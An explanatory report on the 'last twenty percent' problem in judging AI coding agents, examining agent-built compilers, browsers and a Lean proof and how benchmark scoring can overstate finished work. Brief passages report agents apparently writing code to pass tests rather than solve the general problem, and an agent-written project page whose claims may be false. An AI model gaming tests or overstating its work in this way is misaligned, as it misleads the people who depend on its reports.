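# The last twenty percent problem in judging AI software capabilities

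## Why the end of a software project is hard, and what that has to do with judging AI

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line and a file editor. Suppose a company asks one to write a program that turns a shop's orders into invoices. A day later, the agent hands over several thousand lines of code, which pass 190 of the company's 200 automatic tests, or 95%. The company can't tell from that score alone how capable the agent is. The agent might need only another hour to finish. Or it might be able to write only the easy part, and the ten failures might be refunds, partial deliveries and foreign taxes, which it would not get right in a month.

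The last twenty percent problem is that a large piece of software may make an agent look more capable than it is, because the end of the work is the hardest part and often nobody checks it. This matters beyond one company because forecasts of AI progress are based partly on such demonstrations and scores.

The invoice program's code, together with the files around it, is a codebase. A test is a small check that a computer can run, such as checking that an order for two items at €10 each, with 20% tax, comes to €24. If a programmer later adds discounts and orders without a discount start coming to zero, that is a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. On a shared project, the programmer would normally propose the change in a pull request, which the project's maintainers either accept ("merge") or send back. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule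 for scoring them, so that people can compare agents. One widely used benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, takes its tasks from real open-source projects. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, explains in its *Research Update* (2025) that an agent succeeds on one of these tasks if its code passes the tests that came with the original human pull request.

In this report, an artifact is the software that an agent hands over, finished or not. The remaining work is everything needed to turn an artifact that mostly works into software that its users can rely on and its owners can maintain.

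### The ninety-ninety rule, and Brooks's factor of nine

Programmers complained about the end of projects long before AI was involved. In September 1985, Jon Bentley's column in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* printed several pages of short sayings about computing, most of them from readers. Tom Cargill of Bell Labs contributed the saying that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. The joke is that the time adds up to 180%, so a team that believes it has nearly finished is only halfway through. The saying was printed under the heading "Rule of Credibility", but programmers came to call it the ninety-ninety rule. The Jargon File's *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, also gives a gloomier law attributed to the early British computer scientist Douglas Hartree, that the time left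 until a project is complete tends to become constant.

Another saying in the column, from Mary Shaw of Carnegie-Mellon University, hints at why the last tenth takes so long. Shaw estimated that less than 10% of the code has to do with the system's ostensible purpose, and that the rest handles input and output, data validation and other housekeeping. In an invoicing program, for example, the small part adds up the invoice, and the rest includes the code that handles a customer typing a date into the quantity field. None of this was measured, though. One of the last sayings printed in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* was "Eschew clever rules", and Bentley told readers to take all the sayings "with a grain of salt".

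Brooks (1975) had already given a fuller account in *The Mythical Man-Month*, drawing on managing IBM's Operating System/360, a project that came in late and cost several times its estimate. Newspapers occasionally report that two programmers in a garage have built something better than large teams can, and any programmer can believe it. Brooks began by asking why, then, industry had not replaced its teams with such pairs.

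Brooks's answer was that the duo makes something different, a program that is complete in itself and that its author can run on the system used to develop it. To turn that into a product, which anybody can run, test, repair and extend, someone has to generalise the inputs, write many test cases that probe the boundaries, and document the program. Brooks estimated that this work at least triples the cost of a program that its author has already debugged. Turning the program into a component of a larger system is a separate job, which also multiplies the cost by at least three. The component has to match precisely defined interfaces and stay within a budget of memory and computer time, and someone has to test it with the other components, in combinations whose number grows very fast. Software that is both a product and part of a system therefore costs nine times as much as the program, and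 Brooks considered it the truly useful object.

Brooks called the factor for a product a rule of thumb and gave no measurements behind either number. The numbers are still useful because they cover work that Cargill's rule leaves out. Cargill's rule is about the last stretch of the same code, while Brooks starts from a program that is already debugged. The invoice program at 95% has not reached that point, and even if it passed all 200 tests, eight ninths of the cost would still lie ahead by his numbers. Both rules also describe people. An agent can produce documentation and test cases in minutes and might be slower than a person at some other part of the job, so we can't assume that Brooks's ratio from 1975 applies to agents.

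### The 70% problem and the 80% problem

The idea spread to AI in 2024. In April, Willison (2024), on a blog about programming and language models, quoted the programmer Moxie Marlinspike on a tool called vibecheck. Marlinspike found that building 90% of a solution was very fast, but that with a "black box" at the centre of the product, the remaining 10% felt harder to pin down than in a normal engineering problem.

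The version that caught on came that December from Addy Osmani, a developer-tools engineer at Google. Osmani wrote in *The 70% problem* that people who are not engineers get 70% of the way to a working program surprisingly quickly, but then face diminishing returns on the final 30%. Typically, the user asks for a fix to a small bug, the fix breaks something else, and fixing that creates two more problems. An experienced engineer can work out the underlying cause, but a beginner mostly can't. Osmani also described teams whose demonstrations worked very well when used as intended but failed when real users clicked elsewhere. *The 70% Problem*, a short definition on Osmani's site, gives more concrete examples, such as a function that receives no value where it expected an empty list, or a timing bug that appears only under heavy load.

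The evidence for the 70% figure was thin. The number came from a post on X by Peter Yang, who was writing "as a non-engineer", as quoted in Osmani's *Beyond Vibe Coding* (2025). The rest of the evidence was what Osmani had seen while watching dozens of teams. It also isn't clear what the 70% is a percentage of. In the original essay, it means 70% of the way to a finished program. In the book, it means roughly 70% of the requirements. In *AI's 70% Problem* (2025), a talk published by the code editor company Zed, it means about 70% of the code. Osmani measured none of these three quantities, and they can differ. A program could contain 70% of its code and meet none of its requirements.

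The sequel changed the meaning of the number again. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, published in January 2026, Osmani took the figure from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who within weeks had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand, with autocomplete, to leaving 80% of it to agents. Here, 80% is the share of the coding that agents do, which has no fixed relation to how close the result is to finished, though the essay also speaks of AI getting people "80% to an MVP", meaning a first usable version. The main argument had changed too. Conceptual errors had replaced syntax errors: an agent misreads something early and builds a whole feature on the misreading, or writes 1,000 lines where 100 would do. People who merge code they only skimmed also gradually stop understanding their own codebase.

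Osmani had more to cite this time, including industry surveys. In one, 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that were almost right. But surveys record what developers feel and report, and Osmani handles at least one of them carelessly. The essay cites a poll of 5,000 developers by the programmer Armin Ronacher twice, first for 44% who write less than 10% of their code by hand, and later for 44% who write more than 90% of it by hand. These can't be the same 44%. The two essays give a good practitioner's description of where the work went wrong with the tools of late 2024 and late 2025, but they don't estimate how much work an agent's artifact typically leaves.

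### Three claims that travel together

When someone answers an impressive artifact with "yes, but the last 20%", they could mean any of the following.

1. Benchmark scores are higher than the rate at which agents produce finished work.
2. An unfinished artifact says less about an AI's ability to finish than the same artifact would say about a person's.
3. The gap between mostly working and finished does not close as models improve.

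Any of these could hold while the others fail, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) raises the question of whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real open-source issues. We can check whether scores exceed finished work by showing the artifacts that passed to the people who would have to use or maintain them, and counting how many they would accept. Maintainers send back plenty of human work too, so the count means little unless they also judge human pull requests under the same conditions. The kind of score also matters, because an average of 95% over twenty programs could mean nineteen perfect programs and one that does nothing, or twenty programs that are each missing something. A shortfall in finished work, if there is one, may not reflect a shortfall in ability, since a maintainer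 might reject a pull request over something that one round of comments would fix.

The comparison with people is harder to test, and it's probably the one that matters most for the person looking at the invoice program. If a human programmer had delivered it at 95%, most managers would assume that the same programmer could do the rest, because in people the skills tend to come together. They come together less in AI, a pattern usually called "jagged intelligence". The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) illustrates it with systems from Google and OpenAI that solved five of six problems at the 2025 International Math Olympiad, a few months before leading systems struggled with what was essentially a trick question. Dan Luu, a programmer who uses coding agents heavily in daily work, similarly writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other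 notes on agentic coding* that an agent will do things for which anyone would immediately fire a human. These are anecdotes, but they show why the manager's assumption needs checking when the programmer is an AI.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes setting agents to work on two software projects that might take a person 3 to 30 years each. It estimates that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work, with bugs and missing features. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy, one reader compared this to the work of an unlimited supply of programmers who each stay for a few days and then leave. If the project has ready-made tests and an existing program to imitate, each newcomer can pick one failing test, look up what the existing program does, fix that one thing and check that nothing else broke.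 Together they could build something very large even if none of them could plan it. The commenter would expect many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, and code that is hard to maintain, and thought that AI-built copies of existing programs showed roughly that pattern. The post's author broadly agreed, but replied that agents may become unusually good at working this way, in which case the comparison would underestimate them.

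*A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, published on Second Thoughts, makes a related case by comparing two software projects from its author's career. Three people built the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, fixing problems as they came up. Scalyr, a system for analysing huge volumes of log data, took about 100 person-years, and the author doubts that the person who wrote the first could have run the second. But this example is about a person, and if success on the early or small part is weak evidence for people as well, the supposed difference between people and AI gets smaller.

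Other evidence points the other way. Redwood Research's author found that the agents tended to stop before trying serious improvements, and that reminders and further rounds of work kept them going, so poor choices along the way weren't catastrophic. An artifact that is unfinished because the agent stopped early understates what the agent can do. To settle this, researchers would need to collect unfinished artifacts from agents and from people, matched for how much of each one works, then give both groups the same further budget and see who finishes. That experiment would be expensive, but without the human comparison, a low completion rate for agents would show only that finishing is hard, as Cargill had already observed.

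In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy gave the best-known reason to doubt that the gap will close. Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, called progress there a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine. Getting to 99% takes the same amount of work again, and so does getting from there to 99.9%. He thought the same applies to production software, where one mistake can leak millions of people's data, but not to casual programming. Taken literally, the rule supports both sides. After *n* nines the failure rate is 10⁻ⁿ, so each step shrinks the gap in percentage points tenfold but takes the same amount of work. Each step could also take less time than the last if the work gets faster.

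Patel objected that much of the decade in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now bring with them. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models really provide. The Redwood Research post goes further than Patel did, at least for software that is easy and cheap to check. It argues that an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can in principle keep going indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the length of task it can handle should come more easily than the last. But the post's forecast for the end of 2026 depends heavily on the success rate required. It predicted that agents would succeed half the time on such tasks even when they would take a person years to decades, but 90% of the time only when they would take more like hours or days. Osmani's position is somewhere in between. In the first essay, Osmani expected the gap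 between a mostly working project and a finished one to narrow as tools improved, and in the second judged that it was narrowing but had not closed. Osmani also predicted in the second essay that overcomplicated code and unused old code left behind by agents should become less of a problem with better models but won't disappear, because they come from how these systems approach problems.

Evidence on this has to come from testing successive models on the same tasks, with the same rule for what counts as finished and with maintenance included where possible. Evaluators could then plot the test score and the share of finished work on the same graph. The tasks must still be hard enough for the last models in the series. Once models pass every test and finish every task, the two lines meet because neither can go higher, and they can diverge again on a harder benchmark even if no model has changed.

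## Examine a demonstration: what was built, with what help, and what was left out

In February 2026, Anthropic published a C compiler written by agents running its Claude models. This demonstration is useful to examine closely because the researcher who ran the project listed its faults, Anthropic released the full history of the code, and several outsiders tested it.

A compiler translates a program from the language people write it in, in this case C, into instructions for a processor. An assembler then encodes the instructions as machine code, and a linker joins the separate pieces into one file that can run. Developers usually compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, with GCC, a free compiler that thousands of people have worked on since 1987.

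### Sixteen agents and 100,000 lines

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes putting 16 agents to work on one codebase. A script started a new session whenever an agent finished one, so each session began with no memory of the last and relied on notes in the codebase. An agent claimed a job by adding a text file that named the job, which stopped two agents from doing the same one. No agent was in charge, and each usually took the most obvious next problem. Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code. The agents had no internet access.

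The resulting compiler could build a version of Linux 6.9 that starts up on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", a collection of awkward C programs.

The agents still had much to do after reaching a 99% pass rate, though. They hadn't yet moved on to compiling real projects, and they got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel.

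### GCC as a reference program

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But the kernel was a single job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC as a reference program, an existing program whose output shows the correct behaviour. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the mixed kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the script could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again. A standard kernel build has 2,844 C files, and if only one is compiled incorrectly, halving the candidates each time finds it in about 12 builds. Different agents could now work on different bugs in different files. Some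 pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took another round of the same kind of search.

A kernel that won't start gives almost no clue about where the mistake is, and finding a mistake is often harder than fixing it. GCC did much of the finding, and Carlini, not an agent, set it up to do so. This method also works only for a kind of program that already exists, because the agent needs something to compare with. If the company with the invoice program were replacing an old system that produced correct invoices, for example, an agent could compare the two systems order by order.

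The commenter on Redwood Research's post described a similar situation, in which programmers who each stay for a few days can build something large because they can look up what is correct. The compiler is therefore good evidence that agents can rebuild existing software, but weaker evidence that they can build something new.

### What the compiler could not do

Carlini lists several gaps in Claude's compiler. A PC with an x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows at most 32 kB of code for that stage. Claude's compiler could produce correct code for it but needed over 60 kB, so it left that stage to GCC. The assembler and linker, which the agents had come to last, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's versions for the demonstration video. Some projects didn't compile. Programs built with Claude's compiler ran less efficiently than those built with GCC, even with all of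 GCC's optimisations switched off.

Carlini tried hard to get several of the compiler's gaps fixed but didn't fully succeed, because new features and fixes frequently broke things that already worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. So the missing features are probably not explained by the agents stopping early, which Redwood Research found they tend to do.

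Outsiders soon found other problems. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) recounts that within hours of the release, a user reported that the example in the project's instructions, a program that prints one line, didn't compile on a fresh installation of Linux because the compiler couldn't find two standard files. The mistake is small, but it suggests that nobody had tried the compiler on a new machine. The article's tester then tried a standard build of Linux 6.9. All 2,844 C files compiled without errors, but linking failed with more than 40,000 errors. Carlini doesn't give the settings used for the successful kernel builds, so both results may be right.

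The tester also used the compiler to build SQLite, a widely used database, and ran 42 operations on it. The answers were all correct, but the run took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds taken by SQLite built with GCC without optimisation. One query accounts for about 98% of the time, and without it the slowdown is roughly tenfold. On that query, the SQLite from Claude's compiler probably took a different and much longer route to the same answer. If so, the compiler had made a mistake that no test comparing only answers could catch. The tester instead attributes the delay to small slowdowns compounding over about a billion steps. This can't be right, because making every step ten times slower would make the whole query only ten times slower. GCC's version also answered the query in 0.047 seconds, which is too short for a billion steps.

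Other programs slowed down much less. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran tested a small simulator, which ran 2.76 times slower than with optimised GCC but 12% faster than with unoptimised GCC. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical Chips and Cheese article with real measurements, reports an average performance drop of more than 70% across eight standard programs, one of which kept crashing on an ARM processor.

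Chips and Cheese's tester also found that the compiler accepts code with mismatched types, which GCC refuses to compile. According to the project's front page, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, each end-to-end test compiles a program, runs it and compares the output with a stored answer. These tests could hardly have caught the problem, because a program that the compiler should refuse has no output to compare. The page also lists a gap that could do more harm. C lets programmers mark a variable as atomic, so that two parts of a program can change it at the same time without losing a change. Claude's compiler accepts the mark but ignores it. A shop's program that counted orders with an atomic variable might pass every test and then occasionally miss an order on a busy day.

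*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) reviews the code itself. Lattner, who built Clang, another widely used compiler, called the compiler real progress and compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. The agents had laid out a conventional structure almost in one go and kept it coherent across the whole system, whereas earlier coding tools had mainly been good at small pieces. But Lattner saw nothing new in the design, and thought Claude had in effect translated large parts of GCC and of LLVM, the framework under Clang, into Rust. Several choices also suggested that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than solve the general problem, so Lattner expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite.

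The outside tests only partly support that prediction. Most of the programs that outsiders tried gave correct results, although SQLite is weak evidence because the agents had already practised on it. Most of the failures involved things the development tests probably hadn't covered, such as speed, fresh installation and invalid code.

### Cursor's browser

A month before the compiler, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, showed a web browser written by agents. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted on X that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the post drew more than 6 million views.

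Two days after Lin's article, the programmer embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) couldn't find a version among the last 100 that built cleanly. The project's automatic checks were failing, and it had no build instructions. The programmer also pointed out that Cursor had never explicitly said the browser worked, but had implied it with a screenshot and talk of "building a web browser from scratch".

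Cursor soon repaired the build and added instructions. Willison followed them on 19 January and got a working browser, as reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026). Google's home page had a huge plus icon floating near the search button, and Willison's own blog was legible, with a quotation mark repeated where it didn't belong. Judging the agents by the 34 errors would therefore have been too harsh. But it isn't clear who made the final repairs, since Lin credits the agents with only the "vast majority" of the changes.

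In a longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explained that Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser and had chosen to tolerate errors. When Lin's team required every change to be fully correct, work slowed badly because many agents would try to fix the same small mistake. The team instead accepted a low, steady rate of errors, so a person or an agent had to clean up before a release. This is a reasonable way to work, but outsiders first saw the browser before that cleanup.

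Other gaps were larger. Lin said in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), that JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was off because the agents hadn't finished that part. The agents had also used an existing library for two of the main page layout methods. Lin blamed the instructions, which hadn't specified what the agents had to write themselves, and a later run with explicit rules about libraries corrected this. Even so, Cursor's Jordan Topoleski acknowledged many bugs when recalling the project for Research & Development World, but called it a browser "from scratch".

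Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, was impressed that agents could manage such a large codebase at all. But in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, he called the result "definitely not a good browser engine" and noted that two other browser projects, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines each. embedding-shapes later built a browser by steering a single agent for three days. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes this browser, which has 20,000 lines, displays web pages and uses no outside Rust libraries, though it leaves images and text to the operating system. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines by then. Line count is therefore a poor guide to how much agents have achieved.

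### A proof that a computer can check completely

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, which mathematicians had to check by hand. The agents wrote out a simplified version of it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic, the work took 11 days and came to 13 million lines.

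Nobody has to read those lines to trust the result. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so a proof can't be 99% right the way a compiler can pass 99% of its tests. A sceptic only has to check that the agents proved the right statement, left no steps blank and assumed nothing unusual. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has no placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Even if the compiler passed every test, the tests would cover only a sample of the infinitely many possible C programs.

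The proof is also evidence that agents can do the last part of a long job. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of the theorems, which they used to decide what to prove next. They could also check each proof with Lean, and most software has no such checker. To have one for the invoice program, the company would first have to write down exactly what a correct invoice is in every case, including refunds and foreign taxes, and working that out is much of the remaining work.

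A complete check of the proof doesn't show how much the agents could do without help. They followed a known argument and built on Mathlib, and a researcher occasionally told them what to prioritise. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, told Anthropic that such proofs are now robust enough for others to build on. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the proof, only what this kind of checking can now do.

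### Six questions for a demonstration

The compiler and the browser date from early 2026, and newer models have replaced the ones that wrote them. The faults in these programs are a guide to where to look in a new demonstration, but current agents may not make the same mistakes. The questions below apply to any demonstration, and the answers are for the compiler.

1. Who chose the task? Carlini did, to find out what the models could "just barely achieve", so it wasn't an easy showpiece. But as Lattner points out, compilers suit AI unusually well, because their designs follow well-known patterns and it is clear whether they work. Agents may find other software of the same size harder.

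2. How many attempts were there? Carlini had given the same task to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 managed one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 got as far as Linux. This is some evidence that the remaining work shrinks as models improve, although Carlini doesn't say how many runs Opus 4.6 needed.

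3. What did people do? They didn't write the compiler's code or debug it alongside the agents. Carlini specified parts of the design, collected test suites, watched for repeated mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. One user quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* objected that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and finding ways around problems that stopped the agents. The $20,000 covers only the use of the model, not Carlini's time.

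4. Was there a reference program or a test suite? There were both, and they were very good. Without GCC to narrow down the bugs, the agents might not have got the kernel to work at all.

5. What did existing software do? At first, GCC handled the 16-bit stage, and its assembler and linker produced the demonstration. By April 2026, the project's front page listed the compiler's own assembler and linker as the default, and reported that PostgreSQL passed all 237 of its regression tests with them. That would be a real improvement, but Claude wrote almost all of the page, which carries a warning that its claims may be false.

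6. Does anyone use and maintain it now? There is little sign of it. The project has no official releases, and the only paragraph on its front page by a person advises against using the code, because nobody has validated it. Upkeep is also what goes missing when people compare the agents' two weeks with GCC's 37 years. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive also quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that GCC already worked fully in 1987, and that its developers have spent the years since then keeping up with changes in the language and in the computers that run it.

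## Decide what counts as finished before reading the score

Claude's compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but some projects still didn't compile with it. Benchmark scores can mislead in the same way. *GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing 47 small browser games. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 98.0% of the checks on a game's source code and 93.2% of the checks on its behaviour, but only 26 of the 47 games (55.3%) passed every required check. Enthusiasts and sceptics can therefore each quote an accurate figure that supports their view. To avoid this, it helps to choose a completion criterion, a rule for when a task counts as done, before looking at any results.

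### Partial score and strict success

Suppose a benchmark has T tasks, and an agent passes cᵢ of the nᵢ required checks on task i. There are two common ways to turn this into one number:

Partial score = (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + c_T/n_T) / T

Strict success = (number of tasks on which cᵢ = nᵢ) / T

The invoice program passed 190 of its 200 tests, so its partial score is 95% and its strict success is zero. Across twenty programs, an average partial score of 95% is compatible with a strict success rate anywhere from 0% to 95%.

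The gap between the partial score and the strict success rate grows quickly with the number of checks. If a task has n independent checks and the agent passes each with probability p, it passes all of them with probability pⁿ. With 100 checks, an agent that passes each at 99% has a strict success rate of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 95% per check the rate is 0.6%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. Moving from 99% to 99.9%, the third nine in Karpathy's terms, therefore raises strict success from 37% to 90% but the partial score by less than one point. This matters for forecasts because a low strict success rate could be about to rise fast if the partial score is already very high.

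### One mistake can fail many checks

In practice, failures are rarely independent. If the invoice program misreads dates, every test that involves a due date fails. Some tasks are also harder than others. Suppose each task has 100 checks, and an agent passes every check on half its tasks but has an independent 98% chance of passing each check on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but its strict success is about 57%, because it always finishes the easy half. When failures cluster like this, pⁿ underestimates strict success.

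The browser games show how large the error can be. The average game had 7.1 checks on its source code, 2.2 on whether it started properly and 11.4 on core gameplay. GPT-6 Astra passed 98.0%, 99.0% and 92.7% of these, respectively. If the checks were independent, it should have finished about 0.980^7.1 × 0.990^2.2 × 0.927^11.4 of the games, or 36%. The same calculation for three other models, using Zhang and colleagues' results, gives the following.

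| Model | Average on behaviour checks | Strict success if checks were independent | Measured strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 36% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 24% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.3% | 18% | 38.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6% | 0.5% | 14.9% |

The estimates are rough and somewhat too low because they treat every game as having the average number of checks. But that is unlikely to explain MiniMax-M3's result. It finished seven games, when we would expect none if checks passed or failed independently.

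Strict success across the nine agents in the study ranged from 14.9% to 55.3%. It is fairer to compare this with the averages on the behaviour checks, which ranged from 70.6% to 93.2%, than with those on the source-code checks, which ranged from 97.7% to 99.6%. Most of the source-code checks only search for a pattern of text, which could even appear in a comment, so passing 99% of them is little evidence that a game works.

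An earlier benchmark shows more extreme clustering. For *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed features from 24 open-source Python projects and set agents 200 tasks to rewrite them. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average pass rate on the tests for the missing feature, at 45.5%, and fully solved 10.5% of the tasks. Tasks that added to an existing codebase had about 63 of these tests each. If Claude had passed each test independently at the average rate, its chance of passing all 63 would have been less than one in a billion billion, yet it fully solved 21 tasks.

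Part of the explanation may be the kind of mistake Claude made. Its most common failure was a NameError, which Python raises when code refers to an undefined name. A single missing name can crash every test that reaches it, and adding one line might fix dozens of tests. So a partial score can also make an artifact look further from finished than it is.

Zhou and colleagues also let two models see the tests while working on 30 randomly chosen tasks. The share solved rose from 20% to 63% for GPT-5.1-Codex and from 10% to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. So these models could do much of the remaining work once they saw where they fell short, as the compiler agents could once they had GCC to compare with. But the experiment can't rule out that the agents wrote code that fits those tests and little else.

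### Near misses and missing artifacts

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counted a task as solved only if the agent's software passed every hidden test. These tests were automatic checks that the agent couldn't see while it worked. Each agent started with an empty folder, a list of requirements and a description of how other programs would call the finished software, and had two hours to build it. The 17 tasks included a web-address parser and a navigation filter.

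The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's tool Codex, solved 15 of the 17 tasks. On the other two it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. This is good evidence that agents can finish the work, at least for software of this size with exact requirements. But the first 11 tasks were copies of well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training, so the success rate on unfamiliar software is probably lower.

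Weaker agents often came close too. Yang's team tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools. Of the 121 artifacts that were fully tested and failed, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, and 23 of those passed at least 99%. Another 51 runs had no complete test result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything. All of these runs score zero, but an agent that passes 387 of 388 tests has a different problem from one that delivers nothing.

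Evaluators also have to decide in advance whether to count runs that deliver nothing. When Zhang and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V4-Flash to a nominal 30 turns per game, it delivered only 10 of the 47 games in an evaluable state, and 7 of those passed. Its strict success rate was 70% of the games evaluated but 15% of the games requested. With 120 turns, it delivered all 47 and 18 passed, so the rate was 38% by either measure. An evaluator who looked only at evaluated games would conclude that giving the model more turns made it worse.

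### One success in several attempts, or success every time

The same agent may finish a task in one run and fail it in another. In Yang's results, GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in the Codex harness and 12 in OpenCode. With OpenCode, it missed four tasks that it had solved with Codex and solved one that it had missed. It ran each task only once in each harness, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is luck.

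With several attempts per task, evaluators can report how often at least one of k attempts succeeds, usually written pass@k, or how often all k succeed, written pass^k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, these are 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in three of five attempts. There are ten ways to pick three of the five. Every pick contains at least one success, because only two attempts failed, and just one pick contains three successes. The estimates are therefore 100% for pass@3 and 10% for pass^3. Five attempts is a small sample, and if the true success rate were 60%, the correct figures would be 94% and 22%.

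"At least once" suits a user who can easily recognise a correct result. Anthropic could run its agents on a theorem as often as it liked and keep whatever Lean accepted. "Every time" suits work that nobody will check before it is used, such as an agent's unsupervised changes to the invoice program for each new customer. The two success rates can differ widely. On 17 tasks in engineering simulation, Hamdi's team found that Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts 96.5% of the time, and in all three 77.1% of the time.

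A high "at least once" figure doesn't mean that anyone can pick out the right attempt, and an agent's own tests may not help much. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which agents had submitted wrong code. In 28.5% of them, the agent's tests contained the same error as the code.

The outcomes of repeated attempts cluster by task, just as the outcomes of checks do. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the open model Devstral-2 ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 63.5% on a single attempt. If all tasks were equally hard, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on 99% of them, and all five times on 10%. The measured figures were 76.2% and 49.1%. Devstral-2 could therefore solve about half the tasks reliably, but it rarely solved about a quarter of them, and extra attempts help little on that quarter. Milletarì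 and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that evaluators have to calculate each figure for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall average to a power generally gives a different answer.

The choice can also change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each task in a business benchmark. Kimi K3 solved the most tasks at least once, 93.9%, but it solved only 17.6% in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share solved in all 20, at 47.5%. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra on operating ordinary computer programs, the model succeeded on 87.2% of tasks in one attempt and on 88.0% at least once in five attempts.

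It also helps to check that the k in a pass@k score counts attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes scoring code that uses the number of tests where the formula calls for the number of attempts. A single artifact that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 97.6%. Most of the paper's evidence comes from simulated data, so it isn't clear how common this mistake is.

### When one failed check matters

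One failed requirement can make software useless. GPT-6 Astra's version of *Diner Dasher*, one of the 47 browser games, passed every check on its source code, startup and optional extras. But dragging an item from the tray to a customer did nothing, whether by mouse or touch, so nobody could play the game. Because it failed only two checks, it would look nearly finished by a partial score.

A failed check can also be trivial, or the check itself may be wrong. Strict criteria for success sometimes count good work as a failure. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, most of the runs that scored higher than the human reference solution failed because they missed a threshold on at least one measurement or workload. Some of those misses may be serious, for example if a program is fast on average but unusably slow in one situation. But it would be strange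 to conclude from such a result only that the agent couldn't do the task.

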